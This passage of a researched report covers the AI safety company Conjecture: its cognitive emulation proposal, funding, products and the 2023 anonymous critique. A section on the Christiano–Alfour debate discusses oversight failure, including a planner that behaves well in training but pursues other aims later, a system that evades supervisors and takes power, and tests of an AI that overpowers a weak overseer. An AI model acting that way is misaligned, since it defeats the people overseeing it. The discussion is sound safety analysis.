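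One reader who plays chess pointed out that people also rely on this sort of judgement. He calculated a few moves ahead, but most of his skill was an intuition about good positions that he had learned through practice and couldn't teach to anyone. He thought AlphaZero played in much the same way, using an opaque neural network and a search through possible moves. By his account, a machine that was good at chess for the same reasons humans are would contain a lot of Magic. Conjecture had chosen the chess example itself, though it might answer that chess is unusual and that science depends much more on explanation.

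### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Even if Conjecture had solved all of these problems and built a system that took only steps a person could take, those steps could still add up to something no person could do. One reader asked whether an AI that writes at a human level, but produces long texts in seconds and never stops, is still within the range of human ability.

A thousand copies of a human-level system, running day and night at ten times human speed, would do 87.6 million hours of work in a year. A full-time employee works around 1,800 hours a year, so that is nearly 49,000 working years. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that a CoEm should give its user the equivalent of a thousand human-level minds rather than one mind a thousand times as clever. If the mathematician John von Neumann couldn't have invented a certain technology, a CoEm shouldn't be able to either. But in the same interview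 he said that a thousand von Neumanns without a conscience could probably destroy the world, or at least start a world war.

The two statements are compatible if the thousand minds have no aims and the user is responsible. Still, they show that building a system from human-level parts doesn't guarantee that its effects will stay at human level. Large groups of people working for a long time have invented many things that no individual could have, including nuclear weapons.

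Well before the proposal, Gabriel Alfour had worried that a system could be less safe than its parts. On 11 December 2022 he discussed this at length in messages with Paul Christiano, who was then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit. *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* is the transcript. A crux is a point in a disagreement that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it.

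Christiano sketched a simple way to supervise an AI more capable than its supervisors. One part of a network proposes plans, and another answers people's questions about what those plans would lead to. With this help, people score a random sample of the plans, and training favours the kinds that score well. He usually imagined people scoring a plan before anyone carried it out, which makes this a form of process supervision. He saw two main ways the method could fail. The people might judge badly even with help, or the planner might behave well in training only to pursue other aims later.

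Alfour described a case in which the supervisors can judge plans reaching one day ahead, and the planner learns not to propose bad ones. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes something that goes wrong much later, which the supervisors approve. Christiano replied that Alfour had skipped the important step. He argued that the planner and the supervisors are parts of the same network and learn from the same data, so whatever taught the planner to look further ahead should have taught the supervisors too. He asked for one specific mechanism that would help only the planner.

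Alfour answered that the planner would extend beyond the network. It would write notes, use programs and look things up, and a larger system, with the network as only one part, would gradually come to make the decisions. The supervisor could report everything the network believed and still miss what the larger system was doing, which the network might not detect either.

Christiano called this passing the buck. If an AI is hard to align only because it will become part of something else that is hard to align, somebody still has to say where the real difficulty lies. He gave the analogy of people who, before writing was invented, worried about how it would change human values. They could reasonably have left the problem to their descendants, who would have more time and know more about it. Alfour thought AI systems would change much faster than human cultures had. Christiano agreed, but said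 that their ability to solve such problems would also improve faster, so speed alone didn't settle the question.

They nearly agreed on what the crux was. Christiano accepted that a network with something as simple as pencil and paper can think in ways that differ in kind from anything inside the network, and that in principle the combination could take power from everyone without the network representing this internally. He also agreed that RLHF, interpretability and similar techniques would not help much with this problem. But he did not think it was the most urgent one, and he expected well-aligned AI systems to be better placed than people to deal with it.

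Christiano expected AI companies to put between 5 and 50 percent of their total investment into alignment, while Alfour expected 1 to 5 percent and doubted that the money would produce useful research. They also disagreed about how much time the world would get. Christiano thought that in a typical bad case, worrying evidence would lead to one or two years of delay. The evidence he had in mind was laboratory tests in which an AI behaves well until it is clever enough to overpower a deliberately weak overseer. Alfour predicted that companies would dismiss such tests because they took place in a laboratory and the product already on sale seemed harmless.

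Alfour's side of the argument explains much about cognitive emulation. If the danger lies in combining a network with notes, tools and programs, it makes sense to design the whole combination deliberately, not just the network. But Conjecture's design also moves as much thinking as possible out of the network and into the larger system, where Alfour had located the danger. A trace offers some protection, because engineers would at least know where to look. However, people would need to be able to use it to understand what thousands of steps were doing together, and Leahy had argued only that they could understand each step.

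### Competing with unbounded systems

Conjecture admitted that its route to AGI was slower than training one huge network. It compared its own approach to Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 using a lot of knowledge that people had put in by hand. It compared the huge network to AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than Deep Blue with a design that is in some ways simpler. The comparison is unfavorable to Conjecture's approach, since hardly anyone who wanted the best chess program would choose Deep Blue.

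Several readers saw this as the plan's main weakness. They asked whether Conjecture expected lawmakers to ban everything else if CoEms couldn't compete. One reader with a background in neuroscience liked the approach but thought that it would take 10 to 15 years and that dangerous AI was about five years away. The 10-to-15-year estimate assumed a closer imitation of the brain than Conjecture intended, but the concern about timing applies to any slower method.

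Another reader pointed to the sequencing of the human genome, where a second team started years after the first, used a different technique, and finished at about the same time. But the second team's technique was faster, and Conjecture expected its own approach to be slower.

The company answered in July that it meant these systems to be less powerful, because nobody knew how to build superhuman autonomous black boxes safely. Its second answer was that a business might prefer a system whose work its staff can read and correct, even if a rival model is more capable. This is plausible for accounts or legal documents, where mistakes are expensive and people already check each other's work, but it would not stop a laboratory that wants superintelligence for its own sake.

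Leahy's other answer was to slow the rivals down. He told Greenberg that coordination was essential and that governments should step in and stop the race. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he said that with a working CoEm he would produce enormous amounts of value and offer people whatever they wanted in return for not building AGI. He also expected Conjecture to work with one or more governments to keep the system secure.

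*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, a critique posted on 24 April 2023, asked whether the proposal was a safer kind of AI or "just another horse entering the race". It objected that Conjecture was presenting itself, as other AI companies already had, as the good people who ought to have the powerful machine. It argued that outsiders would see a locked-down system and a promise that it was safe, as they did with a black box. Rivals might also hear that a new architecture worked and copy it without the precautions.

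That criticism applies most to the plan to trade with everyone, which would require Conjecture to use a method it had described as slower and still get ahead of much richer companies. It applies less to the call for governments to intervene, because a legal limit on unbounded systems would give bounded ones time to develop. The proposal makes far more sense with such a limit, so the technical plan depended on a political success that Conjecture couldn't achieve through engineering.

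One reader expected much less of Conjecture after the announcement, arguing that a small organisation does most good by making things that others can use, as Conjecture had with its interpretability research and "Simulators". Cognitive emulation, in this reader's view, had little connection to anyone else's work, so it would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another reader replied that nobody knew how to solve alignment, and that most researchers neglected unusual proposals like this one, which had a high chance of achieving nothing and a small chance of achieving a lot.

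Both readers have a point, but secrecy strengthens the first one's argument. A long shot can still be worthwhile if other people learn from the attempt. Conjecture's sparse autoencoder post had reported confusing results on a real language model, but researchers elsewhere still made good use of it because it was public. If a cognitive emulation experiment partly worked and Conjecture kept it private, nobody else could learn which parts had worked.

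## Investors, products and the safety mission, 2022 to 2025

Conjecture needed a lot of money long before it had anything to sell. It trained its own language models, and in its April 2022 announcement it promised pay competitive with that of the largest technology companies. The founders went to venture capitalists, who buy part of a young company in the hope that it will become worth many times more. Conjecture therefore had to become a valuable company while pursuing its purpose of preventing a catastrophe.

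### Why the founders chose venture capital

The announcement argued that a for-profit company could raise large sums quickly and remain free to expand its research. Appealing to more investors would make it easier to choose ones who supported the mission. The company could then promise alignment researchers the security to develop an idea over several years, and its products would bring in additional money.

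In the April question thread, a reader asked why Conjecture needed products when charitable money for AI safety seemed plentiful. The founders replied that they had wanted at least $10 million as soon as possible. Donors such as Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund mostly made smaller grants and hesitated to fund unusual research by an unproven team. They also attached more conditions than the venture capitalists did, which surprised some of the founders. The charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX did not yet exist when the founders started.

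They described this as a judgement about the funding market in 2022, not a principle. They said their strategy would change if Open Philanthropy and FTX offered $200 million a year for alignment research. Without such funding, they thought venture capital was the fastest way to raise a billion dollars while keeping the founders in charge.

Conjecture planned to sell subscription software that ran on its own models. Separate teams would build the products so that they took little time from research. The company would spend its first few months on models and infrastructure, then try out several prototypes and develop the most popular. The founders expected to have plenty of ideas, because they thought existing models could already do many things that no one had turned into a product. They saw no need to push the frontier forward, since they thought keeping up with other companies would be enough.

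When another reader asked how soon the investors would want a profit, the founders said the investors cared more about progress, and that settling on one product would be foolish while the technology was changing so fast. That was probably true in the spring of 2022. But a company can choose its investors only when more want to invest than it needs, and by November Conjecture was describing funding for alignment as heavily constrained.

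### The backers and the sums

The April announcement named seven backers:

- Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub
- Daniel Gross, an investor who had co-founded a start-up accelerator
- Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe
- Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI
- Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos, the cryptocurrency whose core software Alfour's previous firm had worked on
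- Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX

Plural, a European venture fund, invested later through its partner Ian Hogarth. On its page about the investment, Plural acknowledged a real risk that a machine more intelligent than people would not share their preferences. It also saw a commercial reason to invest, because people would rather use safer models. Plural therefore thought alignment would probably become "a key feature of advanced AI systems" and might enable progress across the whole field. Conjecture's founders expected much the same, but this worried them and was part of their case for their infohazard policy.

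It is less clear how much Conjecture raised than who invested. The best-supported figure is roughly $10 million in 2022, which anonymous critics of the company gave in June 2023. Welcome to the Jungle, a jobs website, lists two rounds of $10 million each, in February and October 2022, but gives no source, and the first date is before the company was incorporated. The accounts that Endole reproduces from the company register don't show how much investors paid, but they help narrow down the amount.

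| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | £7.7 million | £2.9 million |
| Total assets | £8.9 million | £4.3 million |
| Liabilities | £21.1 million | £0.4 million |
| Net assets | −£12.2 million | £4.0 million |
| Employees | 25 | 21 |

Conjecture had nearly £8 million in the bank at the end of 2023, after paying a growing staff for almost two years. At 2022 exchange rates, £8 million was worth about $10 million. The company had probably received a good deal more than $10 million, because it seems very unlikely that customers had covered almost all of its costs when it had only one newly released product.

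The liabilities also suggest this. Start-ups often take early investment in a form that counts as debt until it converts into shares. During 2024 Conjecture's liabilities fell by £20.8 million but its cash fell by only £4.8 million, so it can't have paid them off from its cash. Most likely, investors' money converted into shares. If so, the total by the end of 2023 was probably nearer £20 million than £8 million. This is an inference, because the published figures don't show what the liabilities were.

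### The collapse of FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. *Annotated*, White's commentary on Bankman-Fried's own account of the failure, gives the last explicit estimate of the shortfall as around $8 billion. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

A company normally keeps the money an investor has already paid for shares, so the greater damage was to Conjecture's prospects of raising more. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had become a major donor to AI safety during 2022. That August, Conjecture had explained its plans in a shared Slack channel to the fund's staff and about 15 people whom the fund allowed to recommend grants. Conjecture later called this a deeper audit than almost any other AI safety organisation had gone through. The fund was one of the two donors that the founders had said could change their strategy, and three months later it was gone.

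In its retrospective, published twelve days after FTX's bankruptcy, Conjecture did not name FTX but wrote that alignment funding was badly short "even before factoring in recent events". By then the company had begun to hire a product team, so the collapse probably didn't cause the turn towards products, though it made that turn much harder to reverse. According to the anonymous critics, Conjecture also tried to raise another round from investors close to the AI safety movement and largely failed, and lack of money slowed its growth in 2023.

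The episode also exposed a weakness in the plan to choose investors by their support for the mission, because that support does not show where their money comes from or whether there will be more of it. In April the founders had cited their existing backers as examples of such investors. Bankman-Fried did give generously to AI safety, and few people in that movement suspected him.

### Hogarth's shares and the government taskforce

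In June 2023 the British government chose Hogarth to lead its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute and then the AI Security Institute. He owned shares in several AI companies, including Conjecture. Someone in his position might steer a contract towards a company he partly owned, recommend rules that made it more valuable, or learn things in government that would help him as an investor.

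The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, stated that Hogarth would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology last updated in February 2025, records that officials decided four of his investments fell directly within the taskforce's work: Conjecture, Anthropic, Lakera and Stability AI. By then he had sold the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also had to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not share what he learned as chair with his outside interests.

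He sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he took the job, so he could not profit from anything the taskforce did before the sale and had no reason to protect the company. If a share had been worth £10 in June, he would have received £10 for it, whether its value had risen to £30 or fallen to £4 by the time of the sale.

Plural was harder to deal with because Hogarth remained a partner there. He agreed to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. The agreement also covered any direct economic interest in such companies, except where he was a passive minority investor in a collective fund. So he gave up his own shares in Conjecture, but only recused himself from decisions about the fund's stake. Recusal is a weaker safeguard than a sale, though fairly ordinary for a part-time public post. It seems adequate here, since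 Conjecture was so small that its fortunes could hardly have mattered much to the fund.

### From transcription to enterprise customers

In late 2022 Conjecture was setting up a separate brand, Lemma Labs, to build many demonstrations quickly, test them on outside users and continue with those that caught on. Lemma Labs was to use the computing infrastructure that Conjecture had built for research, without taking resources from that research. Conjecture repeated its promise not to build models beyond the state of the art for the sake of a product. When it was founded, it had also said it would ask many alignment researchers about a product's risks before releasing it.

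Conjecture's best-known product was Verbalize, a transcription program that it released in early 2023 and sold to individual users by subscription. The anonymous critics found it easy to use but thought it no more powerful than free alternatives such as OpenAI's Whisper, although they knew of no careful comparison. Established companies including Otter and Fireflies sold similar software. In June 2023 the critics saw no commercial success yet, which was unsurprising so soon after release. They guessed that about a third of the staff worked on products.

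Transcription was a sensible choice from a safety point of view, because transcription software doesn't plan anything and improving it slightly hardly brings AGI closer. In his comment on the retrospective, Ben Pace had suggested that Conjecture look for a small market it could have to itself, where it wouldn't mention machine learning in its branding or inspire dozens of competitors. Verbalize met some of these conditions, but its market was already crowded. Its narrow purpose and familiar technology made it harmless but also easy to replace.

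By February 2024 Conjecture had turned to selling to businesses. In an anniversary post, it wrote that it had grown from 7 people to 20, was "all in" on cognitive emulation and was already working with its first enterprise customers. It promised systems that would carry out each small step of a customer's work with perfect accuracy. Such a system might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but given ten simple tasks in order, it would do all ten every time.

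Leahy called this "the AI businesses actually want to buy", since a company that pays for AI wants its instructions carried out exactly. Perfect accuracy is an extraordinary promise for any system that contains a language model, and the post included no customer names or test results. The post shows how far Conjecture's description of itself had moved since January 2023, when one of its software engineers told Welcome to the Jungle that the company was "at its core" a research lab.

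Conjecture's published accounts don't report its sales, but they show that revenue from enterprise customers fell far short of the company's costs. If all the liabilities became shares in 2024 and the company received no new investment, it lost about £4.6 million that year, or roughly £220,000 for each of its 21 employees.

### Who could overrule the founders

Venture capitalists usually ask for more than a share of the profits. They may want a seat on the board, a veto over major decisions such as selling the company, and regular financial reports. With enough votes, they can replace the chief executive. An investor who thought Conjecture was wasting its talent on theory could then have appointed someone who would train bigger models.

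Conjecture's protection against this was its founders' control of the company. In April 2022 the founders said they held a supermajority of the voting shares and controlled the whole board. They said they had made it very clear to their investors that they intended to keep both indefinitely, even if the company went public. The critics understood that venture capitalists owned around a third of the company, but that stake did not necessarily carry a third of the votes.

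A reader had asked whether shareholders could still sue if Conjecture acted against their financial interests. The founders replied by describing their control of the company, but did not address lawsuits. In Britain, minority shareholders can sue if those in charge run a company in a way that unfairly harms them. An investor who had bought shares knowing that safety came first would probably have a weak case, so the founders' early frankness had legal as well as moral value. The critics' 2023 allegation that investors and safety researchers heard different accounts of the company matters partly for this reason. Plural, at least, publicly described Conjecture as a company dedicated to alignment research.

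Founder control protects the mission from investors, but the founders can still change it. Black left the board in December 2023, and by early 2026 Endole listed Leahy as the only director and the only person with significant control, a legal category that includes anyone with more than a quarter of the votes. Leahy had kept his 2022 promise to remain in charge, but no other director could outvote him if he changed his mind about safety. As infohazard coordinator, he was also the only person who knew about every secret project.

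The critics suggested a "springing" arrangement, in which the founders would keep their financial stake but their votes would pass to an independent board if the company's value crossed some threshold or AGI seemed close. They also thought that OpenAI, where a non-profit board formally controlled the business, was better protected than Conjecture. In November 2023 that board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but employees and investors revolted and he was back within five days. An independent board is still a useful check, but it can fail once a company is too valuable for anyone to want to stop it.

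### When safety and sales diverge

None of these protections helps if the company runs out of money. Verbalize's customers might want it to summarise their meetings as well, then draft the follow-up emails, and finally send them. If a rival offered all this using OpenAI's newest model, Conjecture would have three options. It could train a comparable model, which would take it closer to the race it wants to stop. It could rent OpenAI's model, and part of every subscription would then pay for OpenAI's next one. Or it could do neither and lose the customers. Its investors could put pressure on it without a vote, by declining to put in more money until sales improved.

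The critics described much the same trap, and added that even a harmless product can speed up AI development if its success persuades other people to invest in the field. The founders' promise to stay behind the state of the art does not address that risk. But a small transcription business would have made little difference in 2023, when investors had already seen from ChatGPT what language models could earn. The critics themselves thought Conjecture contributed far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic.

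Cognitive emulation was supposed to remove the conflict, because the product and the safety research would be the same thing. This argument is quite convincing for reliability, because a bank that checks contracts with AI wants few mistakes and readable reasoning as much as a safety researcher does. But the proposal also required bounds on the systems, and customers have much less reason to pay for bounds. Once the bank trusts a system with ten tasks, it will want to use the system for a hundred, give it access to more records and have fewer people check its work. Conjecture would then have a commercial incentive both to make its systems more reliable and to loosen their bounds.

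Conjecture never had enough commercial success to face that choice on a large scale. Its problem was a shortage of cash. At the rate its cash fell in 2024, the £2.9 million left at the end of the year would have lasted about seven months. The company survived well beyond that, so it must have cut its spending or found more money. Besides money from investors and customers, it had public research funding from ARIA, a British government agency.

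## The anonymous critique of June 2023 and the replies

On 12 June 2023 two anonymous authors published a long, mostly unfavourable assessment of Conjecture on LessWrong and the EA Forum. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. Conjecture recruited heavily from effective altruism and had asked the movement's donors for money, so it had reason to care what these readers thought.

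*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023) appeared under the name Omega. Its authors described themselves as a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They thought it would be professionally unwise to give their names, and warned readers not to assume they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. They drew on Conjecture's published posts, conversations with its staff and other researchers, and complaints people had passed on in confidence. They showed a draft to Conjecture and to a small group of experienced alignment researchers.

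| Charge | Evidence offered | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak research for the money and staff | Published posts, and impressions from private conversations | Mostly |
| Little senior research experience | Staff members' careers | Yes |
| Growth ahead of results | Staff numbers on LinkedIn | Yes |
| Different stories for investors and safety researchers | Unnamed sources | No |
| Overstated claims and changes of mind by Leahy | His own public posts | Yes |
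| No clear plan to balance profit and safety | Company statements and the authors' understanding of who owned it | Partly |
| Outreach that puts policymakers off | Unnamed sources and press interviews | Only the interviews |
| Defensive reactions to criticism | Unnamed people who had given private feedback | No |

### Conjecture's reply and the problem of anonymity

Conjecture's executives called the draft "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and declined to answer it point by point. They said that it attacked outdated plans, that it hid so much about private conversations that they couldn't respond, and that it treated mistakes Leahy had publicly admitted as signs of low integrity. They offered to debate anyone in public and asked Omega to rewrite the post as questions and answers. Omega refused, but softened the tone and published the whole reply under the post.

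Conjecture also complained that the post relied mostly on plans the company had shared confidentially with the FTX Future Fund and its grant advisers in August 2022. The critics replied that more than 90 percent of the post came from public information and their own impressions. They also removed a reference to one conversation and some figures about growth plans, which suggests that the draft had contained at least a little private material. Conjecture's reluctance to answer unnamed accusers is understandable, but its silence on hiring, governance and research experience is harder to excuse, because it could have discussed those subjects without knowing who had complained.

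Conjecture thought that a disagreement about strategy was turning into an attack on its reputation. It had criticised effective altruists for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and it argued that anyone who wanted to slow the AI race should push for a ban on superintelligence. The anonymous critics replied that many effective altruists shared Conjecture's worries, and that other companies' faults didn't excuse its own. They were right, but their career advice was still open to Conjecture's argument, because it listed OpenAI's alignment team among the better places to work even though they called OpenAI extremely harmful for the world.

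One reader asked why Omega wrote critiques instead of balanced evaluations, since people who look for faults will find them. Omega replied that organisations already advertise their strengths, while critics get little reward and risk retaliation. A reader called Pablo wanted Omega to give praise and blame the space it thought each deserved, rather than try to offset other people's bias. His approach is more useful, because readers can't tell how much an author has tilted a report to compensate for advertising.

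Another reader, JWS, pointed out that when authors, sources and policymakers are all anonymous, nobody's reputation can support a doubtful claim. Readers also couldn't tell whether either author worked for an organisation that competed with Conjecture for staff or donations. Still, the authors had a reasonable case for staying anonymous. As fiscal sponsor of the training programmes MATS and ARENA in London, Conjecture handled their money and legal arrangements, so a newcomer who wanted a place had a reason not to criticise Conjecture openly.

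### Weak research for the money

In the original post, Omega rated most of Conjecture's published research below the average machine-learning conference paper. Omega wrote that all of it combined might at best meet the standard of a workshop paper, which is usually shorter and less finished. Two days later, Omega edited the paragraph "for clarity" and made it harsher by rating the combined work below workshop standard.

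The authors complained that Conjecture's posts left assumptions unstated, rarely said how confident the writers were, and appeared to cherry-pick evidence. They examined "Simulators", the polytope post and the infohazard policy, three outputs that the company's leaders had been pleased with in the autumn of 2022. They preferred two papers by Redwood Research, which was a reasonable comparison because it had received similar funding and also hired mostly people without research experience in machine learning.

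Conjecture agreed that its output had been weak, as it had already written in its November retrospective, but it disagreed with the critics about the cause. The company thought it had spent too long polishing its work, while the critics found many of the posts hard to understand.

The critique misdescribed "Simulators". It said the essay ends with the idea that a model playing a superintelligent AI will be superintelligent. A LessWrong reader replied that the essay doesn't say this at the end or anywhere else. In fact, janus had argued that a character's skill can't exceed the model's ability.

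The fullest defence came from a commenter, Marius, who had never worked at Conjecture and had doubts about cognitive emulation. He argued that the company was doing "hits-based" research, in which most projects fail and a few successes justify the rest. In his view, it made little sense to judge each post by the standards of a conference paper, because Conjecture ran short projects, labelled the results as preliminary and moved on if they weren't promising. He also thought it had responded well to early disappointments by working faster.

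A lack of important results is hard to interpret. Suppose a good laboratory has a 5 percent chance of an important result from each project, and a poor one has a 1 percent chance. After ten projects, the good laboratory will have nothing important about 60 percent of the time, and the poor one about 90 percent of the time. Ten failures are therefore only about 1.5 times as likely at the poor laboratory as at the good one.

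The same calculation makes it hard for donors to judge a laboratory, because a weak one can always say that its big success is still to come. Another commenter, Rohin, asked how anyone should decide what to fund if results don't count, and wanted specific reasons to expect success. Omega argued similarly that $10 million and a team of twenty was a lot to support on speculation alone, and compared Conjecture with the Alignment Research Center's three-person theory group. Marius replied that only about eight people had worked on Conjecture's public research, and not all of the time.

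### What became of the 2022 work

The authors mentioned the sparse autoencoder post of December 2022 in their description of the company but did not assess it. Marius told them that this post and the one on weight matrices had led several independent researchers to change what they worked on. Omega replied that this roughly matched their internal view of the two posts and asked which new research had come out of them.

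Within a year of the critique, Huben and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all pursued sparse autoencoders, though Conjecture deserves only part of the credit. "Simulators" also had a lasting influence. The work on weight matrices mattered less, and the polytope post and the infohazard policy led to very little.

Conjecture's research group of about eight people produced two widely used ideas in under a year. That is a good record, so the critique was too harsh about the company's combined output. Its complaint about rigour has held up better, since Sharkey and janus both later had second thoughts about claims they had published.

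The authors called an organisation's record one of the best predictors of its future impact, but a record is a good predictor only if the people responsible for it stay. janus (according to Omega, a name shared by two people) left Conjecture in late 2022. Sharkey and many other interpretability researchers left after the company turned to cognitive emulation. According to an EA Forum commenter, Leahy told the team to work on the new agenda, and most of its members resigned. The commenter also said that Conjecture abruptly cancelled an interpretability workshop after some participants had flown to Britain.

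Sharkey and Dan Braun joined Apollo Research, where they continued their interpretability work. Beren Millidge helped lead Zyphra, an American company that trains language models, and Sid Black later worked at the British government's AI Security Institute. By the time of the critique, the success of the sparse autoencoder post was a better reason to fund Apollo than Conjecture.

One LessWrong reader, who had known some of the founders in EleutherAI's early days, partly agreed with the critique. He shared some of the frustration with the research and said that only a few posts, including the polytope post, had reached the quality he expected. He also thought the company should get outside experts to review cognitive emulation. But he did not find the criticism of Leahy's character convincing, though he acknowledged that he considered Leahy a friend.

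### Inexperience and fast growth

On 16 June Omega added a passage about the leaders' limited research experience. Leahy had a computer science degree and two years of professional work in machine learning. Paul Christiano, by contrast, had helped develop training from human feedback before he founded the Alignment Research Center. The authors knew of no comparable advance by anyone senior at Conjecture and recommended that the company find experienced mentors.

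Several readers thought this criticism misunderstood a chief executive's job. One, a soil scientist, saw no problem with having a boss who was not an academic, since the boss's job was to find money and keep the scientists organised. Omega answered that the team as a whole lacked a senior technical expert. Someone then asked whether Millidge counted as one. He probably did, but he had just left, so the criticism fitted Conjecture in June 2023 better than it would have a year earlier.

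The authors also objected that Conjecture had expanded too early, from about four people in late 2021 to at least 22. Start-ups usually try to stay small until they know that customers want their product, and the authors thought a laboratory should likewise find a promising research direction before it expands. A larger team takes more managing, and people defend the projects they are employed to work on. The authors recommended a freeze on hiring junior staff and tentatively suggested shrinking the team.

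One reader disagreed with the critique because Conjecture intended to stay only slightly behind the best models, which takes a lot of engineers. Another thought the company needed more people and money for cognitive emulation to have a chance. Both readers assumed that the plan was sound, which was the point in dispute. Conjecture soon stopped growing anyway, and the loss of its interpretability team supports the critique's warning that a company that has already hired specialists will find it hard to change direction.

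### What Leahy said to whom

The most serious allegation was that Leahy told people whatever they would find most persuasive. Omega cited an unnamed safety researcher who remembered Leahy saying he would tell investors he was very interested in products, although the company mainly worked on safety. In the comments, Omega added that several sources, who had spoken either to investors or to Conjecture's leaders, said the pitch to venture capitalists focused much more on products than the pitch to effective altruists did.

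Marius had heard the opposite from current and former staff, who told him that Leahy was very direct about wanting to reduce the risk of extinction. As far as he knew, every investor understood what they were paying for. He had not spoken to the investors either, and concluded that he couldn't tell who was right. Another commenter had independently heard the same complaint that appeared in the critique and had considered writing a critical post about the company.

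Omega then narrowed the claim to say only that Leahy's pitch to investors made products sound like the company's main purpose, not that he hid his interest in safety. Such a pitch is much harder to distinguish from ordinary salesmanship than concealment would be. Conjecture's public announcement in April 2022 had put alignment first and said that the founders would keep control, so an investor who read it had fair warning. The private conversations may still have been misleading, but no outsider can check them.

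Other charges against Leahy rested on public evidence, including one about his claim, as a student, to have reproduced GPT-2. Omega checked the claim using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model's prediction is spread across, so lower is better. Leahy reported 43.79 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. OpenAI's full model had scored 18.34, and even its smallest version 29.41. Leahy later admitted that his measuring code was faulty, that he had let training and test data mix, and that his published samples came from a model only halfway through training.

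The authors saw this as carelessness about the truth and said they had seen little sign of change since. But they also called the project impressive for an undergraduate and gave Leahy credit for correcting himself publicly. A mistake Leahy made as a student four years earlier is weak evidence about him as a chief executive, especially since he described it himself.

The critics also objected that Leahy had moved from championing open models to one of the strictest secrecy policies in the field, with little new evidence to explain the change. One reader replied that punishing people for changing their minds in public will teach them not to. But Leahy had defended both practices with the same argument about copies and new discoveries. The critics were still right that outsiders shouldn't treat the infohazard policy as a permanent commitment, since Conjecture's leaders could drop it whenever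 they chose.

Omega also blamed Leahy for helping to speed up the AI race through EleutherAI. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, recruited much of his first team from EleutherAI's chat server, and said in February 2023 that EleutherAI had "basically split into two", Stability AI and Conjecture. Leahy could hardly have stopped Mostaque from hiring volunteers, but Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, had privately warned him that an open collective would be hard to control.

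### Profit and secrecy

The critics could find no clear plan for what Conjecture would do if its investors wanted products that sped up AI development, so they had proposed an independent board. They thought OpenAI and Anthropic already had better safeguards. A commenter found this comparison absurd, because OpenAI's charter had not stopped it from creating a profit-seeking company. Conjecture's executives did not address governance in their reply.

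Secrecy made the problem worse. Omega noted that employees often hold technology companies to account by protesting or leaving. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military AI project, after its staff objected, and researchers who worried about OpenAI's direction left to found Anthropic. At Conjecture, an employee might not know that a worrying project existed, though Omega admitted not knowing how much the company kept secret from its staff in practice. One reader thought the danger was small because Leahy had no selfish reason to let AI destroy the world. But a leader can also cause harm by misjudging a project, and secrecy leaves fewer people able to point out the mistake.

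### Outreach to policymakers

According to Omega, unnamed sources said that Conjecture presented itself to government as a group of experts with high standing in AI safety, which Omega thought it was not, and that its outreach was reducing goodwill toward the field. Omega also disliked Leahy's habit of calling AGI "god-like" in interviews, and feared that alarming language would make the risk of extinction seem less credible.

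A LessWrong user, TurnTrout, asked what "experts with stature" meant. Omega replied that they rated Conjecture's expertise below that of several other organisations, mainly because of its research, and that senior researchers they had talked to did not consider it a top laboratory. Erik, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in California, thought this was the wrong test. He said that someone who advises a government needs to have thought hard about the problem, understand AI in general and know the range of opinion among specialists. He thought Leahy did fairly well on these counts, judging mostly by his talks and podcasts, and that the number of people with clearly more expertise was closer to 10 than to 100. Erik would have worried if Conjecture presented disputed views to officials as settled, but he did not see Omega alleging that.

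The authors also worried about the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of many groups can take a step that affects everybody, the group that judges it most favourably decides for all of them. If each of ten groups has an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmful step for a helpful one, the chance that at least one takes it is about 65 percent. A critic of the post replied that effective altruists were themselves responsible for the worst examples of this, because they had supported DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

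Others thought the campaigning should count in Conjecture's favour. One reader asked why the company got so little credit for telling the public that frontier AI development should stop, when better papers might not solve alignment in time. Another recalled the chemist Linus Pauling, who sued the American government over radioactive fallout and picketed the White House. The reader argued that Pauling's extreme position made moderate proposals for disarmament sound reasonable. This tactic can work only if officials can tell the campaigner from the moderates, so it could fail if Conjecture really had claimed to speak for the field. No one in the debate named an official or produced a document to show what the company had said.

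### Whether to work there

The original post said that the critics "would advise against working at Conjecture". They also advised donors to withhold money until the company had addressed their concerns, and asked the community to consider how much it wanted to legitimise Conjecture, for example by giving it a stall at career fairs. Marius thought the advice about jobs needed far more evidence than outsiders could have, and worried that inexperienced applicants would simply follow it.

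Rohin persuaded Marius that public advice against an employer shouldn't need more evidence than public advice in its favour, which people give freely and employers encourage. Marius still wanted Omega to say whom the advice was for. Between 14 and 16 June, Omega revised the advice to recommend most other AI safety organisations over Conjecture. They accepted that Conjecture might be the best choice for a few people who believed in cognitive emulation, could work with little mentoring and would resist pressure to make AI more capable. They had no strong preference between Conjecture and independent research for someone who had only those two options.

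Few of the people arguing had worked at Conjecture. A current employee wrote that the job had helped them grow personally and professionally, and that all six colleagues they asked felt the same. A former employee also recommended working there, especially to people in Europe. But the commenter who described the interpretability team's departure had heard at least half a dozen accounts from people who had worked there or considered it, and none was positive. Neither group is a fair sample, because the six colleagues had chosen to stay and were answering a co-worker, while unhappy people have more reason to tell outsiders about a job.

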